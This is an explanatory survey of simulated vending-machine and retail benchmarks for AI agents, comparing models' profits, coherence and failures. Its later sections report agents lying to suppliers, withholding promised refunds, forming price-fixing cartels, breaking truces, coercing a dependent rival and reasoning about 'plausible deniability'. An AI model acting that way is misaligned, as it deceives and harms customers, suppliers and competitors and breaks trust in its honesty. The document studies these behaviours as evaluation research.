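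The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares nine averages, and the one for Gemini 2.0 Pro has an outsized effect. That model stopped selling on day 25, but its memory did not fill up until day 111. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures also probably come from a single run, because its average and worst results are identical to the cent, which is unlikely across five separate runs. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory causes models to stop selling. A model that writes little each day fills its memory later and also gets through more days before it runs out of messages, so its memory may fill late and its sales may stop late for the same reason.

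The individual cases are more convincing than the correlation. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, weeks before its memory was full, so losing early messages cannot have caused its failure. Sonnet's long run of sales after day 51 shows that an agent could keep selling with a full memory. The full memory may still have done harm, because Sonnet could have lost something important at any time after that.

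Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse. All the agents used their notes about equally, so those with smaller memories did not compensate by writing more down. The result suggests that the additional text did more harm than good, at least for this model. But the agents with only 10,000 tokens also deteriorated over time, so the length of the input was not the only cause.

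A later paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), describes an effect that could explain both findings. In "self-conditioning", errors already in a model's context make further errors more likely. The paper estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three other tests of agents resemble this, though it notes that judging the steps is subjective. If Haiku's context consists largely of its own furious emails, another one is a natural continuation, and a larger memory holds more of them. This explanation is close to Shane's comparison of a language model to an improvising actor, but it is easier to test, because researchers could delete the angry emails halfway through a run and see whether later emails are less angry.

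More elaborate memory aids may not help. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten models long tasks with and without an added memory system. The system improved no model's results and made some worse. They also measured meltdowns, which they define by a sudden jump in how haphazardly an agent uses its tools. Stronger models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, apparently because they tried more ambitious plans. This measure would miss an agent like o3-mini that stops calling tools altogether, so it probably undercounts the kind of breakdowns seen in Vending-Bench.

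### More money and no fee

The experiments that changed the starting balance or the fee matter most for restraint, because they show what an agent did when it had more money than it needed. Backlund and Petersson again used GPT-4o mini and ran each setting five times. They compared units sold rather than net worth, because these changes alter net worth directly.

| Setting | Days of fees the cash would cover | Effect on units sold |
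|---|---|---|
| $500 and $2 a day (standard) | 250 | – |
| $100 and $2 a day | 50 | Much lower |
| $2,500 and $2 a day | 1,250 | Slightly higher, but very variable |
| $500 and no fee | Unlimited | No increase |
| $500 and $5 a day | 100 | Lower; every run over before day 100 |

The agent's results in the two harsher settings can be explained by how little time it has to find a supplier and make a first sale. With $100, it can cover the daily fee for at most fifty days, and fewer once it buys any stock. At $5 a day, the fee alone would use up $500 in 100 days. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a later simulation of merchants, shows the same effect. Every agent survived when it had $50,000 and no running costs, but with $100 and costs of about $11 per trading period, GPT-4o mini went broke in two of its four sessions. Such settings mainly test whether an agent can earn anything before its money runs out.

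The run with $2,500 is more interesting, because the agent had five times as much cash and hardly sold more. There were enough customers for it to sell more, since Sonnet sold more than three times as many units as GPT-4o mini with the standard $500. The agent was also allowed to spend the extra money on the business. In the standard setting, GPT-4o mini often failed before it had sold much, and when it did sell, it charged too little. Extra cash does not help an agent that cannot get its goods into the machine. The flat sales are therefore a case of under-reach, most likely from lack of skill, and are not evidence of whether the agent would have declined money or power that it was not supposed to have.

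Even the finding that sales were flat is uncertain. In the standard setting, GPT-4o mini sold 473 units on average, but only two of its five runs increased its net worth, and the other three failed early. Its worst run sold 65 units. If all three failures sold that few, the two good runs sold about 1,085 each, and one more good run would have raised the average by about 200 units. A single lucky run could therefore make an effect appear, and an unlucky one could hide it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two sets of five runs of the same algorithm can look as if they came from different ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, though far fewer can reveal a large one. That estimate assumes results cluster around an average, whereas these runs tended either to succeed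 or to collapse. Five runs are enough to show that a $5 fee is ruinous, since all five runs with that fee ended early, but too few to show that an extra $2,000 makes no difference. Shi and colleagues list Vending-Bench as not open source, so other researchers cannot simply add more runs.

Agents also left extra money alone in a much larger experiment. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepalese town with 100 agents and gave 5,000 rupees to 20 of them, chosen at random. Nearly two simulated weeks later, 96.7% of the money was still there. Chance is a less likely explanation than in Vending-Bench, because the recipients lived in the same town as the other agents and the experiment ran nine times. However, saving a windfall is sensible for a household but not for a shop with empty shelves. Both results may occur because agents follow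 a routine regardless of their resources. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found such a routine in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made about 14 web searches per question whether it had a budget of 30 tool calls or 100.

Removing the fee should have helped, since the agent kept $2 more each day and could not go bankrupt by waiting. Backlund and Petersson suggest that without the pressure of a recurring cost, the agent got stuck in loops, skipping from one day to the next instead of trying to sell. If so, this would be an unusual form of under-reach, in which an agent works only when waiting costs it money. However, o3-mini also spent long stretches waiting for the next day, even though it was paying the fee. The loops may therefore be a weakness of these models that has little to do with the fee.

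Finding out would require separating the effect of the fee from the effect of reading about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) did this for programming agents with a limit on how much text they could process. Tighter limits lowered their success rate. Telling them the limit helped no more than adding a sentence with no content, which raised success by 7.2 percentage points over saying nothing. An equivalent test in Vending-Bench would charge some agents a fee without mentioning it and tell others about a fee that the simulation never collects. If only the agents that read about a fee kept trying to sell, Backlund and Petersson's explanation would have much better support.

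## Newer simulations and whether agents now manage coherently

Andon Labs replaced its first simulation with Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. Many agents in the older version had broken down within weeks over a late delivery. The best agents now keep the business going for a simulated year and finish with more than twenty times the money they started with. Other researchers have since simulated a supermarket, online shops and a network of vending machines, and found that most agents performed well below the level of a competent manager.

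### A full year with unreliable suppliers

The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for one vending machine, this time on a street in San Francisco. In the system prompt, Andon Labs tells the agent that it is named Charles Paxton, works for a company named Vendings and Stuff, and will get no help from the company. The agent orders stock from wholesalers by email, as before. Card payments reach its account within a day, but it has to collect cash itself. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with at most 2,000 in the first version.

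The new difficulties come from Andon Labs' experience with real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or deliver a worse deal than they offered. Honest suppliers also ask for more than they would accept, so the agent can save money by haggling. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds. To help the agent handle these problems, Andon Labs gave it better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. It kept the formula that calculates sales from prices, the day of the week and the weather.

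Only the bank balance at the end of the year counts toward the score. An agent that finishes with $300 worth of drinks in storage gets no credit for them, whereas the first version would have counted them in full. An agent that stopped work in the first version could keep its remaining $476, but in this version the daily fee would use up the starting money in 250 days and the run would end in bankruptcy. An agent that breaks down late in the year can still finish with a high balance. If it earned $8,000 in nine months and then did nothing, it would lose only about $180 in fees.

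### How the scores have risen

Andon Labs averages several runs for each model. Its leaderboard gives the number as five, while its September 2026 post says six for the newest models. The leading scores over the year were:

| Model | Date of result | Average money balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,017.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,181.87 |
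| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,514.70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484.21 |

The best average has tripled in a year. Claude Opus 5 ranked first in July, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. At least three models from OpenAI and Google have since passed it. The November figure comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs.

Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, roughly what Gemini 3 Pro had made the previous November. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and finished with an average of $35, but Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs puts a margin of $2,094 either way on Opus 5's average, so small gaps in the ranking mean little.

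Andon Labs finds that the leading models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and to buy at good prices. Only the steady rate is a direct sign of coherence, because an agent can remember everything and still buy poorly, or get good prices by lying to suppliers, as Andon Labs found several models doing.

GPT-5.1 was a poor buyer. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and that supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6. A gullible human buyer could have made the same expensive errors.

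Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem and came only twelfth in November, with $9,628.48. According to 新智元, it recognised the simulation and recalled the original Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has a reference price and a price elasticity. It suspected a set-up when a supplier closed and treated a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. If a can sells for $2 and a good buyer gets it for $1, Fable would pay $1.40 and earn 60 cents instead of a dollar.

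Fable's suspicions were partly right, because Vending-Bench 2 does contain suppliers who cheat or close, and a small order limits the loss when one of them does. But Fable could have ordered more once a supplier had proved reliable, and the lower price would have raised its profit, so its small orders are under-reach. Andon Labs thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score, and 新智元 adds that problems with Fable's memory also contributed.

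The balance doesn't include the fees for running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which made 93% as much money as Astra. Astra's fees are small compared with its profit of about $15,000, so for these models the fees would not determine whether the business was worth running.

### What a good strategy could earn

Vending-Bench 2 has no maximum score. In principle, an agent could sell goods worth far more than snacks and talk its suppliers, which are also language models, into charging nothing. Andon Labs estimated what a good but imperfect strategy would earn. It took the most profitable item any agent found in the first runs, family-size Doritos, and assumed that a good player could get suppliers to halve the price. It also assumed the player could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine.

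On these assumptions, the machine would make $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212 in all. Adding the starting balance brings the total to about $62,700. Andon Labs gives the total as roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI repeats that figure in its description of the test.

Andon Labs calls its assumptions conservative. Its real machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500, and people often talk the agents that run those machines into giving things away. The comparison with real customers is not very convincing, because those customers were haggling with an agent inclined to accommodate them, and a simulated supplier instructed to exploit its buyers may concede much less. Nobody has published a run, by a person or a program, that comes near $63,000, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guide to how much agents could still improve.

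At launch, Gemini 3 Pro made less than 9% of what a skilled human was estimated to be able to earn. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 26%, though Epoch AI still describes the best models as capturing only a small fraction of the human figure. Andon Labs' linear trend through the leading models rises by $822 a month, and at that pace models would take almost five years to reach the full estimate. Progress may well be less steady than that, because so much of the estimate depends on the single skill of bargaining.

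### Twenty machines and a rule to beat

The estimate describes a hypothetical player, but Shi and colleagues compared their agents with a rival that actually ran the same business. In AutoVend, which they published in October 2026, one agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 days in places such as factories, university buildings, apartment blocks, hotels and offices. The agent can choose from 1,372 products, and a product that sells well at one site may not sell at all at another.

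All the machines draw on one warehouse. Orders normally take three days to reach it, and stock can't be sold until somebody takes it to a machine. A visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day, regardless of how many items the visitor loads, so the agent has to visit often enough to keep the machines stocked without spending the profit on visits. The network also costs a fixed 80 yuan a day, and every unit in the warehouse adds 0.03 yuan. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and each expired unit that a customer buys brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

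Shi and colleagues modeled customer demand on six months of sales at 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 units. They tested the model on eight weeks of sales they had not used to fit it. It predicted total sales to within 0.7% but individual machines only roughly, with errors for a single machine in a single week averaging 47% of sales. Repeating each machine's average from the previous four weeks gave errors of 56%.

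The final score is cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost, as in the first Vending-Bench. The agent learns from the system prompt that its cash can fall below zero without incurring interest or ending the run. Agents are therefore allowed to borrow, and none can fail for lack of capital.

The rival is a short program that follows a fixed rule. The core of the rule, which economists published in 1951, weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having too much:

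share of periods in which stock should cover demand = profit lost per missed sale ÷ (profit lost per missed sale + cost per unsold unit)

Suppose a missed sale loses 3 yuan of profit and a leftover unit costs 1 yuan in rent and spoilage. The program should then hold enough to meet demand in 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of weeks. If that means 50 units, and it has 20 in stock and 10 on the way, it orders 20 more. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, refills each site weekly, favours products that have sold well, and tests small price changes. It uses only information that the agents can also see.

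Each of the five models ran the business three times.

| Manager | Average final net assets (yuan) | How full the machines were | Stock wasted | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 88.9% | 0.60% | 3,950 |
| Fixed rule | 210,970 | 64.7% | 0.17% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 60.7% | 0.27% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82.4% | 1.85% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32.5% | 0.16% | 1,013 |
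| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42.3% | 0.60% | 517 |

All 15 runs made money, whereas an agent that did nothing would have lost 14,400 yuan in fixed fees. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. None of the other 12 runs matched the rule, so bad luck in one or two runs cannot explain the other models' weak averages. All the runs took place in the same simulated world, however, and the models might rank differently with other sites and customers.

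GPT-6.1 Sol probably won mainly by keeping its machines nearly full, since the simulated customers buy more from a full machine. It wasted more stock than the rule, chose slightly less profitable products and placed them less well. Moving the same selections between sites could have raised expected profit by about 7%, against less than 3% for the rule. Shi and colleagues estimate that its prices cost it about 30 yuan per machine per day, or some 600 yuan a day across the network, by far the largest shortfall of any model.

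GPT-6.1 Sol produced 2.9 times the growth in assets that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, but cost about 80 times as much in fees. An owner who could not afford GPT-6.1 Sol would have done better with the 1951 rule than with any of the other four models.

### Empty machines and unwanted stock

Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks careful by most measures of thrift, but it often left its machines empty. It wasted the least stock, lost the least through bad prices, and earned the most gross profit for each yuan tied up in goods. Its machines were completely empty on 25.21% of site-days (one machine on one day), or about 900 of the 3,600 in a run. Only 60 of those fell in the first three days, before any order could arrive. DeepSeek's machines were empty only on those 60 site-days, or 1.67% of the total.

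Sonnet often had suitable products in the warehouse while the machines stood empty. The rule made an average profit of about 47 yuan per machine per day after all costs, so at that rate one day with an empty machine cost more than the 35-yuan visit that would have filled it for several days. Sonnet's system prompt stated that a fuller machine sells faster, and no instruction limited how often it could send someone. Its empty machines are a clear case of under-reach. They also account for some of its good marks, because an agent that puts few goods on sale has little to throw away and loses less from a wrong price.

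The cause is less certain. Sonnet may have been trying to save on visits, or it may have lost track of which machines were running out, although a report each morning listed the stock in every machine. Like Fable 5.2, another Claude model, Sonnet kept its business small and safe, but Opus 5's success on Vending-Bench 2 suggests that this is not true of Claude models in general.

Kimi K3 made the opposite mistake in one of its runs. Between days 136 and 169, it placed the same order for 21 products six times. Some of the products were running low, but others had recorded no sales in that period. It ordered another 80 units of one of these when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse. The existing units would have filled almost eleven machines on their own, and storing them cost about 65 yuan a day.

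Kimi's overbuying is best classed as incoherence, because the agent acted as if it needed goods that it already had. The quantities alone might look like an attempt to pile up resources, but the purchases gave it no power and no prospect of profit, and nothing in Shi and colleagues' account suggests that it bought the goods for any further purpose. It seems to have repeated an old shopping list without checking the warehouse, which it could have done for free. Luna's candle orders at the San Francisco boutique probably came from the same kind of mistake.

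Kimi also made the reverse error in a different run. It planned deliveries to seven sites from a warehouse total of 4,701 units, but all 49 transfers failed because the warehouse didn't have enough of the particular products. It then ended the day and waited for its next order to arrive. Kimi's results varied more between runs than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 46% of their average, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

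DeepSeek V4.1 Flash visited some machines too often. In one run, it paid 35 yuan to visit a campus machine that had made only 5.14 yuan of gross profit since the previous day's visit, and it added just four units. GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It then sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it tried the same four impossible transfers and made the same correction.

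GLM's repeated mistake may help explain why the agents did not improve with experience. Shi and colleagues compared daily growth in net assets on days 16 to 45 with growth on days 136 to 165. Growth fell in 13 of the 15 runs, and the average fell for all five models. By the later period, the agents had months of sales figures and should have known their customers better. Several did improve in some respect, such as waste or pricing. DeepSeek raised its gross profit, but higher spending on storage and visits offset most of the gain.

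Shi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The simulated year starts on 1 January in Shanghai, so the early period covers the Lunar New Year holidays and the later one runs from mid-May to mid-June. Weather, holidays and stock levels differed between the periods, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents learned nothing. Running the same agent twice in the later period, once with its accumulated notes and once without, would show more directly whether its experience helped.

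### A supermarket and two online shops

Three other simulations from 2026 also found agents falling short, though they measured performance differently. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put seven models in charge of a supermarket for 180 days. Only a few lasted the full period, and even the strongest finished far behind an "oracle", a comparison policy with information the agents lacked. The early failures are more worrying than the gap with the oracle, since no agent could be expected to match it. Zhang and colleagues blame the agents' poor results on gathering too little evidence, deciding on superficial grounds and having no consistent long-term policy.

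*MerchantBench* (2026) compares agents with a human baseline, which is fairer than comparing them with an oracle. It simulates an online seller for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records. Eight models, each in two scaffolds, completed 48 runs in total and performed substantially worse than the human baseline. This agrees with AutoVend, where a simple rule beat four of five models, and makes it less likely that AutoVend's results are specific to vending machines.

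The most varied results come from *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models each ran an online retail business five times for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two runs by GPT-5.5 ended as early as day 17, before the business had received any customer payments.

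GPT-5.5 averaged $7,523.84 on Vending-Bench 2, so it could evidently run a business for a year. The timing of payments is a plausible reason the online shops fared differently. A vending machine's card takings arrive within a day, but the online shops had to wait for their money, and an agent that spends its cash on stock in the first week may have nothing left to pay its bills in the third. If this is what happened, GPT-5.5 understood its situation reasonably well but misjudged its cash flow, a mistake that has bankrupted many human founders.

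*E-Commerce Bench* also addresses a weakness of Vending-Bench 2, where an agent can in principle talk a supplier into an absurd price because a language model determines what the supplier accepts. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a fixed program makes every decision about prices and concessions, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. GPT-5.6 Sol's profit there suggests that strong models can make money without talking suppliers into absurd prices.

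### Mismanagement in place of breakdown

The failures that Shi and colleagues describe in AutoVend are mostly those of a mediocre manager, such as idle machines, surplus stock and wasted trips. None resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI or Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-second ultimatum. The leading models on Vending-Bench 2 also keep working at the same rate all year, even though they receive more bad news than in the simulation where earlier models broke down. Such breakdowns seem to have become rare among the best models of late 2026.

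This is not true of every model. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its money on Vending-Bench 2, and most of the agents managing supermarkets in *RetailBench* failed before the end. A bankrupt agent may still have been coherent, and only by reading its messages can we tell whether it misread the business or stopped making sense. Agents could not fail this way in AutoVend, because it let them run up debts at no cost.

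Some of the newer errors also look like mild versions of the old ones. Kimi repeated an order and GLM repeated an impossible delivery, much as Haiku had kept sending its supplier the same complaint. But Kimi and GLM went on running the business, so their repeated errors cost them some profit without ending the run. An agent that can track its orders and prices for most of a year is also more likely to know what it has promised a supplier or customer. If it breaks a promise, forgetfulness is a less convincing explanation than it was for the agents of 2025.

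## Lying, withheld refunds and price-fixing in the simulations

Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers, suppliers and rival shopkeepers while setting a record on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Andon Labs, which had meant to test how well Opus 4.6 could run the business, found it highly motivated to win and more prone to worrying actions than its predecessors. In at least one case, the model deliberately broke a promise.

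### A refund of $3.50

Andon Labs told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to have as much money as possible in the bank after a year, according to Claude World (2026), a site for Claude users. The site describes this as the only instruction, but Anthropic quotes others, including one that gives the agent "full agency" over the machine.

Opus 4.6 had promised a customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund, then noticed that it had never sent the money. It first planned to tell her that the payment had gone through, but dropped the idea because this would be dishonest and she would keep writing. It then considered ignoring her, since she might give up. Next it decided to pay, because dealing with more emails would take time worth more than $3.50. Finally it decided not to pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters", and turned to the next day's delivery and the search for cheaper suppliers.

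Anthropic confirms that each action used up part of the simulated day, so time was a real concern. But Opus 4.6 knew that it had promised Bonnie the money and that a false excuse would be a lie. Forgetfulness and false beliefs could explain many of Claudius's errors in the office shop, but they don't explain Opus 4.6's behavior here.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes what seems to be the same refund, for an expired Snickers bar. Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a reprint of a Sky News article, reports that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself at the end of the year on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". If a typical refund was $3.50, saving $500 would mean not refunding about 143 customers, and the savings would equal roughly 6% of the model's average final balance. The agent may have miscounted its savings, but it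 evidently treated withholding refunds as a strategy.

Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers about exclusivity. A wholesaler may accept a lower price from a shop that promises to buy from nobody else, because it expects to get all the shop's orders. If the shop is buying elsewhere, the wholesaler has given up money for nothing. The model also invented quotes from rival suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that falsely claimed to have a cheaper offer from a competing distributor, and calls this very similar to what Opus 4.6 had done. Human buyers bluff like this too, and a supplier can ask to see the other quote, but checking where else a customer shops is much harder.

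### Several machines at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms. An agent could also report a rival to the management. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent that charges more than its rivals may sell very little.

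Anthropic quotes part of the Arena's system prompt in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells each agent to outperform the others and maximise its profits relative to theirs. It also tells them that only the most profitable agents may continue operating after the year ends and that the others face shutdown. An agent that values continuing to operate therefore has a second reason to win.

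Competition of this kind pushes prices down towards what the goods cost. Sellers can avoid that by forming a cartel, a group that agrees to keep prices up. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes such price-fixing illegal in the United States. Opus 4.6 told one rival that it and another agent, "Owen Johnson", were charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and asked the rival to charge about the same. After the price of water rose to $3, Opus 4.6 wrote that its pricing coordination had worked.

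Some of Opus 4.6's other dealings were merely tough. When an OpenAI model's machine ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised the price of its own by 75%. It also sold Kit Kats and Snickers at a large markup to competitors that badly needed them, Futurism reports. Many human shopkeepers would charge more for something nobody else had, and the competitors could have refused to buy. Opus 4.6 went further when it deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

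### A dependent rival and an honest winner

Anthropic's next models behaved no better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) groups Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as models that formed cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Not every model did all three, however. According to Anthropic, when Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 competed, Mythos Preview used its control of supplies this way but Opus 4.6 did not.

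Andon Labs tested an early version of Mythos Preview in the Arena against Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and found it substantially more aggressive than either. It turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to control the competitor's prices. It also detected that its supplier had sent a duplicate shipment without billing for it, and kept the goods.

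The threat to the dependent competitor was the closest any agent in these trials came to building up power over someone else and using it. That power covered only one simulated vending machine, and the agent used it to pursue its assigned goal of earning more than the others. But a wholesaler could pressure a real shop in the same way, and a manager who did so without asking the owner would expose the owner to serious legal risk.

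Anthropic called the test a valuable source of evidence because its own tests seldom combined several agents with long tasks. It regretted being unable to give Andon Labs access to the final model. It expected the final version to behave at least modestly better, based on its other tests. That may be so, but those tests mostly lacked the long competition in which the early version had behaved badly.

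OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed that an agent could win without such methods. On 23 April 2026, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relayed a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Andon Labs' results. GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as Opus 4.6 had done. Altman stood to gain from this comparison, but Andon Labs drew the same lesson in a post that the *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*, an online reading list, gives the title "Bad Behavior Is Not Necessary".

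GPT-5.5's win is more notable because Opus 4.7 made about $3,400 more when each model had a machine to itself. Opus 4.7's lies may have helped it there, where suppliers could not share information and no rival sold the same drinks next door, but they were not enough for it to win the Arena.

### Better conduct and lower profits

In late May 2026, Andon Labs reported that it had found no cases in Claude Opus 4.8 of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the three earlier models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. It did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models on Vending-Bench 2 and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

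Most of the problems Andon Labs describes with Opus 4.8 were management errors that it could have avoided while staying honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more for a Coke than its neighbours and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning".

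Part of the loss may still have resulted from honesty. Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers, got them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Finding out how much the lies were worth would require comparing the discounts Opus 4.7 got with and without them.

Andon Labs favors memory problems as the explanation for Opus 4.8's drop in performance. It ran the model again at a lower reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting. The model did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it had written about five times as much, so its context window filled up sooner and the program had to condense the record more than twice as often. Each time, the agent could lose details it needed later. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, which probably made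 things worse. In a post collected by Backlist, Petersson wrote that Anthropic's system card for the model explained the drop, and that weakness against adversarial agents was one cause.

Opus 4.8 described its own price-fixing as collusion. In one run, it considered whether a deal was the kind of "collusion" that another agent might report. It noted that it had seen no rule against coordinating prices, agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Later it wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly". It often threatened a price war when other agents charged less than the agreed price, and told one of them that it and a partner had far larger reserves.

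When Opus 4.8 did turn down an unethical deal, Andon Labs thinks it usually did so to avoid the consequences. It declined to join one cartel because joining was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than the short-term gains from collusion. This contrast is a little overstated, because declining something because the rules forbid it can also be restraint. But an agent that refuses mainly to avoid getting caught may accept when it expects no one to find out.

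Sonnet 4.5's refusal to collude is one of the clearest examples of restraint in any of these trials. It understood that collusion would be profitable, but said it declined because collusion would be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 also ran the newsroom shop that gave away its stock to people who presented a forged board resolution. Training it to be an agreeable assistant may have made it both well-behaved and easy to take advantage of. If so, making later models tougher in business could have weakened both traits.

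### Nine cartels in twelve runs

Price-fixing cartels reappeared with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In internal business simulations separate from the Arena, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

The emails are further evidence of this difference. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The share of its messages that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high, so it must have sent about twelve times as many messages about coordination, or more.

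In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 may have refused out of restraint, or because refusing was good business. If two of three sellers agree to raise their prices and most customers buy from the cheapest machine, the third does best by staying out and charging slightly less. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing GPT-5.5's reasons, or finding a case in which joining the cartel would clearly have earned it more.

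Fable 5 finished last of the three despite its proposals. It also earned less than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every level of reasoning effort. Misconduct did not guarantee good results, and GPT-5.5 had won without it.

Fable 5 often described its actions as wrong before it took them. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and ruled it out. Later in the run, it considered an agreement with a rival because both were losing money in a price war, and reasoned that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training has rewarded it, but look for excuses to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Fable 5 did this more than any other model the firm had tested.

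In one example from NeuronFeed, Fable 5 wrote to a rival that it would not enter into any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match its rivals' higher prices because that would probably earn everyone the most. US law generally forbids such agreements but allows a shop to copy a competitor's price on its own initiative. Fable 5 may have kept its real plan to itself, but the plan appears to have been legal.

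Fable 5's treatment of another competitor was closer to what Mythos Preview had done. It planned to sell inventory to the competitor to lock it into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had suggested this, and Fable 5 is a separate model, so the early version of Mythos Preview can't have been an isolated case.

Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud that might have made money, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The firm tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act and have little to do with how much harm it does. Outright fraud is easier to flag than a quiet agreement on prices. Another possibility is that developers train their models to refuse obvious crimes, and a friendly email about the price of water looks more like ordinary business. Andon Labs could test these explanations by offering Fable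 5 a chance to commit fraud that nobody could detect.

### Who won in July

Anthropic announced on 25 July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. The day before, Opus 5 had competed in an Arena round against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its conduct looks much worse in figures from TechFeed and from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

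| Model | Final balance in the Arena | Truces broken, all runs | Refunds paid, six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 | – |

Some outlets named the wrong winner of the Arena, the contest where the collusion took place. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three competing machines and then puts Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182. That figure is Opus 5's average on Vending-Bench 2, where it had no competitors. TechFeed, which reports the two tests separately, and TechRepublic both say GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, so Opus 5 came second.

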